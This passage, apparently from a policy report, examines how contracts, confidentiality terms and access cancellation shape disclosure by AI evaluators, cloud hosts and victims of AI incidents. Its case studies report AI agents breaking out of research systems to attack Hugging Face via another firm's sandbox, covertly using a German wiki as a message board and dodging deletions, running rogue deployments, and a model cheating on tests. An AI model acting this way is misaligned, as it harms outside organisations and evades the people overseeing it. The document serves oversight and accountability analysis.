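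The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. In a letter quoted by Associated Press (2026), they say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Korbak defends disappearing messages as basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and OpenAI concedes that the use of Signal was not its only reason for the firings. The researchers' strongest complaint is that OpenAI gave them no written explanation of what they had mishandled. An employer may have good reasons to keep such details from the public, but it has fewer reasons to keep them from the employees concerned, who can't answer an unspecified accusation.

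Several facts that could settle the dispute are not public:

- what information OpenAI believes the researchers mishandled
- whether it reached METR, Greenblatt personally, a journalist or nobody
- whether any of it concerned an AI incident
- what OpenAI meant by a breach "beyond" the matters in the letter
- what instructions the three had received about talking to METR.

Without these facts, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished safety advocacy or enforced a reasonable rule. Either way, its remaining employees may become more cautious. They have seen OpenAI fire its main contact for METR, apparently over how he talked to METR, and may not know which conversation was the problem. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues say they are now afraid to talk to third parties. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but their fear would be natural.

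### OpenAI's rules for employee conversations

Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI instead announced work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The protocols include rules on talking to employees.

The most detailed public account of these rules concerns Apollo, which is placing six evaluators inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI approves in advance which employees the evaluators may speak with. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak with employees it hasn't yet approved.

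Apollo also can't publish information based on an employee's remarks unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to the statement thezvi reproduces. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its working conditions publicly as an essential part of the pilot.

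Some check on employees' remarks is sensible, because an engineer may misremember an event or repeat a rumour. But OpenAI, the company under assessment, supplies the confirmation. Apollo can look for its own evidence instead, though it may need records that OpenAI can withhold. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can refuse to provide information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Apollo's own announcement sets out these grounds.

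Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, was due to begin a six-week pilot assessment with OpenAI in early December. OpenAI decides which of its researchers Transluce's staff may consult and which models and documents they may examine. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report publicly which further access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce can also take a disagreement directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings. The committee may therefore learn of a problem that OpenAI has kept out of the public version.

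Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Access to Slack matters more when conversations are restricted, because an evaluator who could read employees' ordinary discussions might discover an unreported problem without anyone having to risk approaching an outsider.

All three dismissed researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Balesni recalls that in his last week at the company, outside evaluators were already negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and says nobody had a good answer. OpenAI has replied to such criticism that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that the company expects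 to deepen these relationships.

### Case-by-case approval or a list of exclusions

A developer can keep everything confidential unless it approves a particular conversation. OpenAI seems to have worked roughly this way, since Balesni needed authorisation to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and the November terms add a list of approved people. Alternatively, it can tell employees to share whatever an evaluator needs except for specified kinds of information. Anthropic announced such a rule for METR in October, with exceptions for categories such as model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak.

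The rules differ most when an employee is unsure whether they may share something. An OpenAI employee without approval has to stay silent or ask the company, while an Anthropic employee can check whether the information is on the list and, if it isn't, talk to METR. Anthropic's wording also makes sharing the expected behaviour, so an employee who answers candidly is following company policy.

Suppose an engineer knows that a company's agents were using an unauthorised message board in May. The company has given an evaluator records from July only, and the engineer thinks the evaluator does not know about the earlier activity.

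If an employee needs approval to tell the evaluator about the missing May records, she must ask the company that chose the July records. It might agree that leaving out May was a mistake and send the missing records. If it refuses, the evaluator may never learn that she asked. Asking also makes her the obvious suspect for a tip-off if the evaluator later asks the company about May.

Apollo's terms would help her somewhat more. If she is on the approved list, she can tell Apollo about the message board, and Apollo can request the logs. If OpenAI won't provide them or confirm her account, Apollo can disclose that it didn't get an attestation but can't publish what she said. If she isn't on the list, she can still approach Apollo, but OpenAI will learn of it before she can explain what is missing, which few employees worried about their jobs would accept.

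Under Anthropic's rule, she could tell METR about the message board, because she could describe it without revealing model architecture, customer data or legal advice. METR could then use its access to internal systems to search for the records itself.

The list is much less helpful if the missing fact is about the model's design. If the engineer knows of a change that makes a new model write down less of its reasoning, an evaluator judging whether the company can monitor the model would want to know about it. But the change may count as architecture, in which case the engineer can't describe it. She might still be able to tell METR that something important falls within an excluded category, depending on how Anthropic words the rule.

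One advantage of case-by-case approval is that a specialist might notice a sensitive detail that looks harmless to an employee. For example, an expert could learn something about a model's design from how quickly it produces answers. A company can't take back a secret after an employee has shared it. That justifies offering employees quick advice in doubtful cases, but it's a weaker reason to require permission for every conversation.

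A list like Anthropic's would also have barred OpenAI's researchers from sharing model designs, but if they shared none, it could have given them a clear standard to cite in their defence. It would not have resolved the argument over Signal, because a list of excluded subjects doesn't cover which channels employees may use. Employees also need an approved channel that keeps a record. Once messages have disappeared, OpenAI can't use them to check what its researchers told Greenblatt, and the researchers can't use them to prove that they kept its secrets.

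## The power to cancel access

A developer can stop giving an outside evaluator models to test, though it can't fire the evaluator as OpenAI fired three of its researchers. Developers' published standard terms for customers show the usual forms of this power, but an evaluator that negotiated its own contract may have better or worse terms.

### How a developer can end access

Termination for cause ends a contract because the other side has broken it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses and anyone who uses Claude through an API, which lets software send prompts to the model. Either side can terminate for a "material breach" after 30 days' notice describing the breach, unless the other side fixes it in that time. An evaluator that publishes only what its contract allows has not breached it by publishing, so a developer couldn't properly use a clause like this to end the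 contract.

Termination for convenience doesn't require a breach. Under the same terms, either side may end the agreement "at any time for convenience", although Anthropic must give 30 days' notice and the customer can leave at once. The *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, which makes the Grok models, let either side terminate "in its sole discretion upon 30 days' notice". Thirty days include 20 to 22 weekdays, about the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for a basic evaluation, so a customer that received notice might have time for one last test of a released model.

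A developer can end access by not renewing a contract. SpaceXSI's subscriptions normally last a year and renew automatically, but either side can stop the renewal with 30 days' written notice. An evaluator hired to test a single model has even less protection, because its contract ends with the job, and the developer can decline to invite it to test the next model without giving notice or a reason.

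Suspension cuts off access while the contract continues. Anthropic may suspend a business customer if it "reasonably believes or determines" that there is a risk to its services or that the customer is breaking its usage rules. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access once the problem is fixed, but accepts no liability for the customer's losses during the suspension. A customer that disputes the decision must try to settle informally for 45 days and then go to arbitration, unless it can persuade a court to step in sooner. By the time the dispute is resolved, a report on a newly released model may be of little use.

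The rules for individual users can be looser. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, let the company suspend or terminate a user's account if it determines that their use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". OpenAI could argue that testing its model to produce an embarrassing report harms the company. That would be a strained reading, and users can appeal, but the appeal goes to OpenAI's own support team.

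A developer can also reduce access without ending it. If SpaceXSI reasonably believes that a customer is breaking its rules, it may slow the customer's use or block particular prompts and answers without warning. This could delay a safety test or distort its results. A researcher who didn't know about the block might record a missing answer as a refusal by the model and conclude that the model was safer than it was.

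### Why an evaluator might stay silent

These powers can discourage publication even when no clause forbids it, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an evaluator values publishing a critical finding at 10 units, for the recognition and the satisfaction of doing its job, and values future access to the developer's models at 100. If it says nothing, it keeps its access but forgoes the 10 units.

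If *p* is the probability that the evaluator will lose its access for publishing, then publishing is worth 10 − 100*p* units. The evaluator breaks even at a risk of 10%, so it should publish if the risk is lower and stay silent if it is higher. For example, publishing is worth 5 units at a risk of 5% and −10 units at 20%.

The evaluator has to estimate this probability and may guess wrong. An evaluator that expects retaliation may stay silent even if the developer would never punish criticism. Termination for convenience makes the estimate harder because the developer can end a contract without explaining why. When another evaluator loses its contract this way, the reason could be retaliation, a budget cut or poor work.

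Changing the evaluator's circumstances changes the answer:

| Circumstance (invented figures) | Highest risk at which publishing still pays |
|---|---|
| One developer provides all 100 units | 10% |
| Five developers provide 20 units each, and only the one criticised might leave | 50% |
| Five developers provide 20 units each, but all would leave together | 10% |
| Fees make up 60 of the 100 units, and a grant would replace them | 25% |
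| A reputation for candour brings another 20 units from donors or other clients | 30% |
| Silence has a 50% chance of coming out later, at a cost of 60 units | 40% |
| A legal duty to publish carries a certain penalty of 100 units for silence | Any risk |

Having several clients protects an evaluator only if they react separately to a critical report. If other developers treat the report as a sign that the evaluator will embarrass them too, five clients offer no more protection than one. But they might instead become more willing to hire the evaluator, since a developer that wants the public to believe a favourable report has reason to choose an evaluator known for publishing unfavourable ones.

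Outside funding replaces the developer's fees, but the evaluator still depends on the developer for access. A public duty to disclose incidents changes more, because the evaluator no longer has to decide whether to report them. The developer would also find it harder to treat publication as a hostile act if the evaluator had no choice.

An evaluator can also soften a report instead of suppressing it. Suppose full publication carries a 5% risk and is worth 5 units after the expected loss. A milder version might be worth 8 units before any loss and carry a risk of only 1%, leaving 7. The evaluator would then choose the milder version, even though full publication is better than silence. Softening is probably a more common problem than complete silence, and it is harder to notice because readers still get a report.

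The 10 units also include only the value of publication to the evaluator. A warning might be worth 500 units to the people it protects, but few of them will ever pay the evaluator for it. Many evaluators care about those people, which should make them more willing to publish than a purely commercial calculation implies.

### METR's account of the pressure

METR has been unusually open about how its relationships with developers affect its work. In a footnote to its May 2026 report on four companies' internal AI agents, it wrote that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". It said this had affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit option, and smaller judgement calls, such as setting a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

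METR also left out some unflattering claims that it says were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful author might have dropped them anyway, so the public may have lost little. But the omission appears in a list of ways relationships shaped the report, and readers can't judge the claims without seeing them.

METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This is reasonable, because a ranking could hurt whichever company had shared the most. But it also keeps readers from learning whether one developer is more careful than another, which is what many of them would most like to know. METR stands by its conclusions despite these influences.

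These choices resemble the milder report in the calculation. METR published serious findings, including that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The influence METR describes affected redactions, comparisons and secondary criticisms.

Developers pay METR no fee that they could withhold, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all given it access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If one of these companies withdrew them over a report, the loss could disrupt work unrelated to that report.

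A paid evaluator has the same need for access and would lose its fee too. The effect depends on how much of its income comes from that developer, and could be serious for a company with only a few large customers, such as Irregular.

Much of METR's work also requires a company's cooperation. Its website lists 22 risk assessments and labels 19 of them as partnerships. METR did the other three without company involvement, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Both developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of their models, so an evaluator can run its own copy and nobody can cancel its access. This doesn't help an evaluator study an unreleased Claude or GPT model.

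### What happened after critical reports

So far, METR seems to have kept its access to Anthropic and OpenAI despite criticizing them. In May 2026 it found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported a claim about the risk of automated research. In September METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that it lists as a partnership, and in October Anthropic gave six METR employees much wider access. About a month after METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on its tests, OpenAI invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

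This is evidence against the fear that any criticism will end an evaluator's relationship with a developer, but it is limited evidence about evaluators in general, because dropping METR would attract far more attention than dropping a small firm with a confidential contract. METR's reports also reflected the compromises it describes, so its experience can't show how developers would have responded to blunter reports.

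*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University policy brief, claims that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. The brief draws partly on its authors' experience of testing models. It doesn't name any suspended researcher or describe what they had published, so readers can't tell whether a company was punishing a finding or enforcing a rule against the method used to obtain it.

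Even a clear case of retaliation could be hard to recognise from outside, because a company can terminate for convenience without giving a reason, or simply not invite an evaluator, without sending any notice. The evaluator may also be unable to complain publicly. Business terms that OpenAI issued in May 2025 barred each side from making "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without permission. On its face, that would stop a suspended customer from announcing the suspension. A customer whose contract had ended could probably speak, because the clause isn't among those listed as surviving the end of the agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, records that a newer version of the agreement took effect on 1 January 2026.

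### Researchers who have no negotiated contract

Many people who test AI models have no special agreement with the developer. They open an ordinary account, accept the standard terms and start asking questions. The developer can close the account if their tests break its rules.

Klyman and colleagues examined the developers of GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini, Llama 2, Command, Midjourney v6 and Inflection-1, and found that none of the seven offered comprehensive protection for this kind of research. Several of those models were already old when their brief appeared in February 2025, so its findings describe an earlier period.

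Most of the protection covered traditional security research, such as finding a way into somebody else's account. OpenAI, Google and Meta offered rewards and legal protection for that work. These promises didn't usually cover someone investigating whether a model would help build a cyber weapon. Meta also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which made its promise hard to rely on.

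Three developers went further. Cohere, which makes the Command models, allowed deliberate stress tests if researchers disclosed flaws appropriately, but made no explicit legal promise. After seeing a draft of the study, OpenAI extended its protection to research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, to academic research on model safety. Anthropic began rewarding people who found new, general ways around its models' safeguards in especially dangerous fields. Klyman and colleagues welcomed these exceptions but found their scope unclear.

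A researcher could also apply to a company's access programme. The companies generally chose who took part, which allowed favouritism, and some programmes didn't respond to applicants, who then had to wait or risk losing their accounts by testing without approval. Klyman and colleagues add that suspensions can make researchers reluctant to examine certain risks at all. The expected loss from testing may exceed the expected gain even before a researcher has a finding to publish.

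Developers' newer standard terms still restrict the methods that safety researchers use. OpenAI forbids ChatGPT users from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations", and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain a similar rule. Neither clause has an exception for good-faith research, so researchers who want to test safeguards by bypassing them need separate permission or a programme that covers the work.

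OpenAI also bars ChatGPT users from extracting answers automatically, and Anthropic generally bars automated access to its consumer services. These rules protect the companies from people who copy model outputs on a large scale, but they also make rare failures hard to find, because it is impractical to type a dangerous prompt 3,000 times by hand. Researchers can automate tests through an API, but the business terms that apply there have their own restrictions.

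Google's general terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, ban jailbreaking (using crafted prompts to defeat a model's safeguards) "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs". This is an explicit exception for research, but Google decides what its programmes cover.

Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers to "disclose Generated Output to a third party" without written permission. A researcher who got a dangerous answer from a preview model would need that permission to show it to the public, or even to another expert for a second opinion. Google exempts certain models when customers use them through its business platform. In an April 2026 version, the exempt models included Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the ban doesn't apply to every important preview.

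SpaceXSI treats its non-public beta products as confidential, and the duty normally lasts five years after the agreement ends. The company also claims to own customers' suggestions and other "feedback" about its services. A researcher who privately sends SpaceXSI a report with recommendations might give the company rights over the text. SpaceXSI wouldn't own the underlying facts, but the researcher would do well to agree with the company on who owns the report before sending it.

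Anthropic bars consumers from using its services for conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, this could cover a test designed to obtain an embarrassing answer for publication, although the clause doesn't mention criticism and its drafters may have been thinking of fraud or harassment. Users also agree not to oppose an injunction if they break this part of the terms. A court might refuse to enforce such a broad promise against honest criticism, but a researcher without a lawyer may be unwilling to test that in court.

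By contrast, the main text of Anthropic's commercial terms does not ban publishing test results. Customers own the model's answers, which Anthropic treats as the customer's confidential information. In the OpenAI contract excerpts, the outputs of unreleased models are instead OpenAI's confidential information. A paying customer who tests a released model may therefore have more freedom to publish than an evaluator who saw the same model before release.

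Losing an account can also mean losing evidence. Anthropic may delete a consumer's conversations when it closes the account, and SpaceXSI normally deletes business customers' prompts and answers within 30 days. Researchers who keep their own copies can still publish what they found, but they can't rerun the test if the developer disputes the result or claims to have fixed the problem.

### The developer's reasons for keeping this power

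The standard clauses list several dangers that could justify a quick suspension, including attacks on the service, misuse and unlawful access. In the Irregular case, Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations a day before it identified any break-in. If it had needed to prove a breach of contract and then allow 30 days to fix it, models might have kept running in test environments that were open to the internet. The parties still disagree about the cause, and a developer can't wait to settle such a dispute before stopping a dangerous test.

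Leaks are harder to prove than an open network connection, and the damage from a leak is permanent, so a developer may want to end access on reasonable suspicion. Some innocent evaluators would lose access as a result.

Misuse creates a different problem, because a safety researcher and a criminal may send a model the same request. Klyman and colleagues, who want safe harbours for good-faith research, accept that companies will struggle to tell the two apart. They suggest that companies approve some research in advance, or at least review suspensions that seem unfair, with help from credible outsiders.

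A developer that cuts off access because of a leak, misuse or a security failure can state that reason. These problems therefore support a right to suspend access immediately and explain afterwards, but they are much weaker grounds for a right to end access permanently without explanation.

Developers have more ordinary reasons to want that wider right. Their budgets may change, or an evaluator may be slow or careless without breaking its contract. Forcing a developer to keep working with an evaluator it distrusts could also produce poor assessments, since evaluators get much of their useful information through the developer's voluntary cooperation. Developers might also refuse to give access if they couldn't later cancel it.

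But a developer might also call an evaluator "careless" because it disliked the evaluator's conclusions. If the developer had to give a written reason, the evaluator could answer it, and other evaluators could judge whether they faced the same risk. The developer could give a false reason, but it would have some trouble calling an evaluator incompetent after a critical report if it had recently praised the evaluator's work.

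Termination for convenience protects evaluators too. An evaluator that believes a developer is misusing its name or withholding records can end the contract without proving it in court. Its departure could alert the public to a problem it must keep confidential, but only if the public knew it had been working with the developer.

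## Cloud providers and companies hit by an incident

Developers rent large amounts of computing power from cloud companies, whose equipment may carry the traffic when a model breaks out. A cloud company may therefore hold evidence of an incident that no evaluator has seen, but it has usually promised to keep its customers' business confidential. The organisations that a model breaks into have often made no such promise to the developer.

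### What a host can see

A cloud provider knows who rents each machine, how much computing power it uses and where it sends its traffic. The provider normally doesn't look at what customers do inside their machines, partly because few customers would accept that. It might notice one customer's machines sending thousands of requests to an unrelated company, but it couldn't easily tell whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent was responsible.

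The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face passed through several companies' systems. OpenAI's agents first reached a machine with internet access inside OpenAI's research systems. They then took over a sandbox, an isolated space for running code, that a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs had left open to the internet, and used it to launch the attack on Hugging Face.

Each company could probably see only its own part of the incident. Only OpenAI had the agents' transcripts. Hugging Face had a record of the commands the attacker ran on its systems. Modal could identify the customer whose sandbox was running the code, and that customer might have had logs of incoming requests.

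### Confidentiality and notice in cloud contracts

A cloud contract usually treats the customer's data as confidential and lets the provider use it only to run and protect the service or to obey the law. It is less clear whether the provider must keep quiet about an attack that came from a customer's machines. Common Paper's general-purpose form covers anything the recipient should reasonably understand to be confidential, and a customer would have a good argument that this includes a security failure in its account. A provider can often shut down the attacking machine without telling the victim who was renting it.

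Cloud contracts also commonly require the provider to notify the customer of a security breach. The customer then decides whether to tell anyone else, unless the law requires disclosure. Similarly, under European data-protection law, a host that only processes personal data for a customer reports a breach to that customer, and the customer must then notify the regulator, where feasible within 72 hours of learning of the breach, according to Mondaq.

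Like OpenAI's rule for its suppliers, this order works badly when the customer's own model is causing the damage. The developer gets the warning, but the company under attack, which has no contract with the provider, may not get one.

Many notice clauses cover only failures of the provider's own security. Modal says its platform worked as intended and the fault lay in its customer's code, so such a clause might not have required Modal to warn even that customer.

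### Bans on publishing benchmark results

Some technology contracts restrict what customers may publish about a product's performance. In 1983 David DeWitt and two colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's did badly. Oracle then changed its licence to forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission. Other software companies copied the idea, and people in the industry still call such terms "DeWitt clauses".

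Oracle's version works like a veto over an evaluator's report, except that it applies to every customer. Amazon's cloud business later wrote a milder rule that let customers publish benchmarks of its services if they also released everything needed to repeat the test. In return, Amazon could benchmark those customers' products.

A DeWitt clause could matter for AI safety if a customer used a cloud company's service to test a model. A model's score on ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were taking before they attacked Hugging Face, would probably count as a benchmark result. A customer might still be free to report that the model had broken into another company during the test, since that describes an event rather than the product's performance. But the cloud company could argue that the event was part of the test, so a cautious customer might ask for permission before reporting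 it.

Amazon's milder rule discourages misleading comparisons by letting other people check the results. But the material needed to repeat a dangerous cyber test could include working attack code, which a responsible safety researcher would want to withhold.

### How the Hugging Face break-in became public

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the same week it detected the intrusion. It describes how the attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then collected passwords and access keys and spread through several groups of machines over a weekend. At the time, Hugging Face had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and was still checking whether the attacker had reached any customer data.

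Hugging Face had already closed the security hole and reported the attack to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which let software log in to the site. The advice was useful immediately, even though the company could not yet say who had attacked it. It had used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but it couldn't identify the model.

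Publication also appears to have helped OpenAI discover what its agents had done. According to Mondaq, OpenAI said it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure, and on 21 July it announced that the agents were its own. Willison dates OpenAI's discovery to 19 July. Reuters had reported that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and somebody had alerted the FBI. OpenAI said the report contained inaccuracies but did not elaborate, according to Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026).

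This is a good argument for letting victims speak publicly early. A private warning would have been enough if Hugging Face had known whom to warn, but it did not. A public description of the attack gave every developer a reason to check its own systems.

### Modal and its unnamed customer

OpenAI's first disclosure did not include how many companies its agents had reached. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the agents had broken into four accounts at four other services, and it promised to notify the services' owners directly. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* reports that, according to OpenAI, the agents used one account to relay traffic and prepare the attack, used another to store data, and only read information in the other two.

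OpenAI did not name the services. Hugging Face's more detailed timeline, published the same day, mentioned a sandbox on "a third-party provider's infrastructure" but did not name the provider either. Reuters then reported that the provider was Modal, and Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed that the agents had reached one of its customers.

Bubna did not name the customer, but he said its mistake was letting anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes without logging in. This account protected Modal's reputation by making clear that Modal's own platform had not failed. A confidentiality clause might have required him to withhold the customer's name.

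The name may have come out anyway, because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites one person familiar with the matter who connected the system to CyberGym, a project run by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. The same group created ExploitGym, the test the agents had been told to solve. If the source is right, the agents broke into a system linked to the test's makers. That would be important evidence about why they chose it, and readers could not have learned it from Modal's or OpenAI's statements.

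There was a reasonable case for withholding the customer's name until the customer had closed the open sandbox. After that, the main remaining reasons were embarrassment and whatever Modal had promised in its contract.

### The German programming wiki

In May 2026 OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers, to exchange messages about their tasks. Anyone could edit the site, so they didn't need to break in. Willison gives a timeline of what followed:

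- 24 May: agents began posting lists of links
- 2 June: a human moderator noticed the posts and deleted them as spam
- 16 June: activity surged, with about 13,000 edits over the next week
- 19 June: agents noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made backup copies whose names began with "ZZZ"
- 22 June: the edits stopped
- 1–2 July: agents made a last group of edits on a different topic.

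The moderator was apparently free to tell anyone about the edits, but had little reason to think they were an AI incident. The public learned of it through two outsiders, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher. They told Reuters they had found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI agents, and they published their report in early September.

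OpenAI already knew, but published accounts differ on how long it had known. Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board* says weeks, citing Reuters' sources, while Nolan says months. Willison presumes that the edits stopped on 22 June because OpenAI shut the agents down. If OpenAI did so because it had found the wiki, it had known for more than ten weeks when the report appeared. But the agents may instead have stopped because their training run had ended.

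OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and so did not belong in a report on that incident. That is a fair reason to leave it out of that report, but OpenAI could have published a separate notice. The company also said it had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. It denied a claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*.

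Once the wiki was public, other people searched for similar messages and found at least ten more sites that the agents seemed to have used, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. OpenAI did not directly answer questions about the total or explain why it had kept the activity quiet. Nolan reports that the company has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

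Von Arx and Byrd could find the messages because the agents had left them on a public website. Searching public websites would not have revealed the break-in at Modal's customer, and it works only while the pages still exist.

### Whether these organisations had contracts with OpenAI

Hugging Face may well have had a contract with OpenAI. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack using leading models from commercial providers. Hugging Face did not name the providers, but OpenAI is an obvious candidate. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. OpenAI has also published open models on Hugging Face's site, so it is presumably a user there.

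An ordinary customer contract with OpenAI would probably not have prevented Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July. Hugging Face described an attack on its own systems, using its own logs rather than information from OpenAI, and did not know that OpenAI was involved. OpenAI's 2025 ban on public statements about a business relationship would hardly cover a report on an unidentified attacker.

The two companies may have signed an NDA after 21 July, when they could share information about the same attack. This would be normal between companies investigating a breach. Neither has published one. If one exists, it could help explain why both companies left Modal's name out of their 28 July accounts, but courtesy towards Modal would explain it equally well.

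It is also unknown whether Modal had a contract with OpenAI. Modal sells computing power for AI work, so OpenAI could be a customer or a competitor's supplier. Modal certainly had a contract with the customer whose sandbox the agents used, and that contract is the more likely reason for leaving out the customer's name.

There is no known contract between OpenAI and the German wiki's operators, and one seems unlikely because anyone could edit the site. There is also no sign that Von Arx or Byrd owed OpenAI confidentiality. Even if they had signed a standard NDA, its exception for public information should have covered pages that anyone could read.

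### Comparing the delays

| Who knew | Known duty of silence to OpenAI | How the information came out |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | None known, though it may have been a customer | It published within days of detecting the attack |
| Modal Labs | None known | An executive confirmed it to Reuters 12 days after Hugging Face's first disclosure |
| The wiki's moderator | None known | The moderator deleted the posts as spam |
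| Von Arx and Byrd | None known | They published within about two weeks of finding the posts |
| OpenAI | Not applicable | It revealed its role in the Hugging Face attack within days of discovering it, but did not disclose the wiki activity before the researchers did |

Incidents involving Irregular's clients took much longer to become public than the ones Hugging Face and the two researchers published. For example, the public learned of the Gemini break-ins about seven weeks after Irregular warned Google. This difference is consistent with confidentiality clauses causing delay.

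It also fits other explanations. Hugging Face had users who needed to replace their access tokens, and it might have faced legal claims if it had kept quiet. As the victim, it also had less reason for embarrassment than Irregular, whose own test environments had let the models out. Von Arx and Byrd were looking for hidden incidents to publicize. All of them might have published quickly even under a contract that discouraged it, and Irregular might have stayed quiet without such a contract.

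OpenAI needed nobody else's permission to admit what its own agents had done, yet it disclosed one incident within days and left another unpublished for weeks or months. The incident it disclosed quickly was one that Hugging Face had already made public. OpenAI's incentives seem to explain the difference in timing better than any contract does.

The cases are also a biased sample, since they include only incidents that eventually became public. If 20 companies without any contract had noticed similar attacks and said nothing, they would not appear in the table. The moderator's response shows how easily an incident can go unreported, because a person can see its effects and mistake them for something ordinary.

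A better study could start with the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI had alerted by early October. For each one, researchers would record when OpenAI sent the warning, whether the organisation had signed anything with OpenAI, and whether and when it told the public. They would also need to compare organisations of similar size that had suffered similar harm, because a hospital with stolen records has different duties from a hobby website, whatever contracts either has signed. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this study now, since the company has not published the list.

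Even without that study, these cases show one way a contract can matter. Hugging Face could publish before it had identified the attacker because the facts came from its own systems. Under terms like those OpenAI and Anthropic publish, an evaluator that found the same attack in a developer's transcripts would have needed the developer's permission to disclose it.

### SpaceX's power over Anthropic's computing

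A supplier's contract can also give the developer a reason not to disclose incidents. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, also controls the rival Grok models. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, notes that the press release didn't mention this condition and that it was unclear whether the contract contained it.

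The companies' public filings confirm a broader right but not the one Musk described. According to the passage from SpaceX's share prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes, either party may end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The passage does not mention harm. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX did not file the agreements themselves with the US securities regulator and cited the short exit period as a reason. Musk's post is therefore evidence of what he believed SpaceX could do, or what he wanted Anthropic to think it could do.

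Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October, gives newer terms. Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing through 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was available. Neither side can cancel before the initial periods end in January and March 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). After that, either can leave on 90 days' notice.

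If the contract does contain a harm clause, it could discourage disclosure. Suppose Anthropic discovers that Claude has damaged an outside company's systems. If Anthropic publishes this, SpaceX learns about the damage and can argue that the clause applies. A break-in at one company would hardly count as harm to humanity in the ordinary sense, but Anthropic might have to argue this with a competitor while looking for replacement computers. If Anthropic said nothing, SpaceX might never have grounds to invoke the clause.

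The 90-day exit could have the same effect from 2027 even without a harm clause, because SpaceX wouldn't need a reason to leave. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, thought the wording mattered less than Musk, who "can change his mind". The threat would be serious, since Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a shortage of computing power is a significant risk to its business. But SpaceX would lose a very large customer by leaving, so it has a strong reason not to do so over a minor incident.

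So far there is no sign that the arrangement has stopped Anthropic from disclosing incidents. It disclosed all four of the Claude break-ins after Musk's post. The two companies were still amending their agreements in October, and the planned monthly payment had grown from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion. Anthropic could therefore admit to serious incidents without losing the deal, though these disclosures don't show whether it has kept others to itself.

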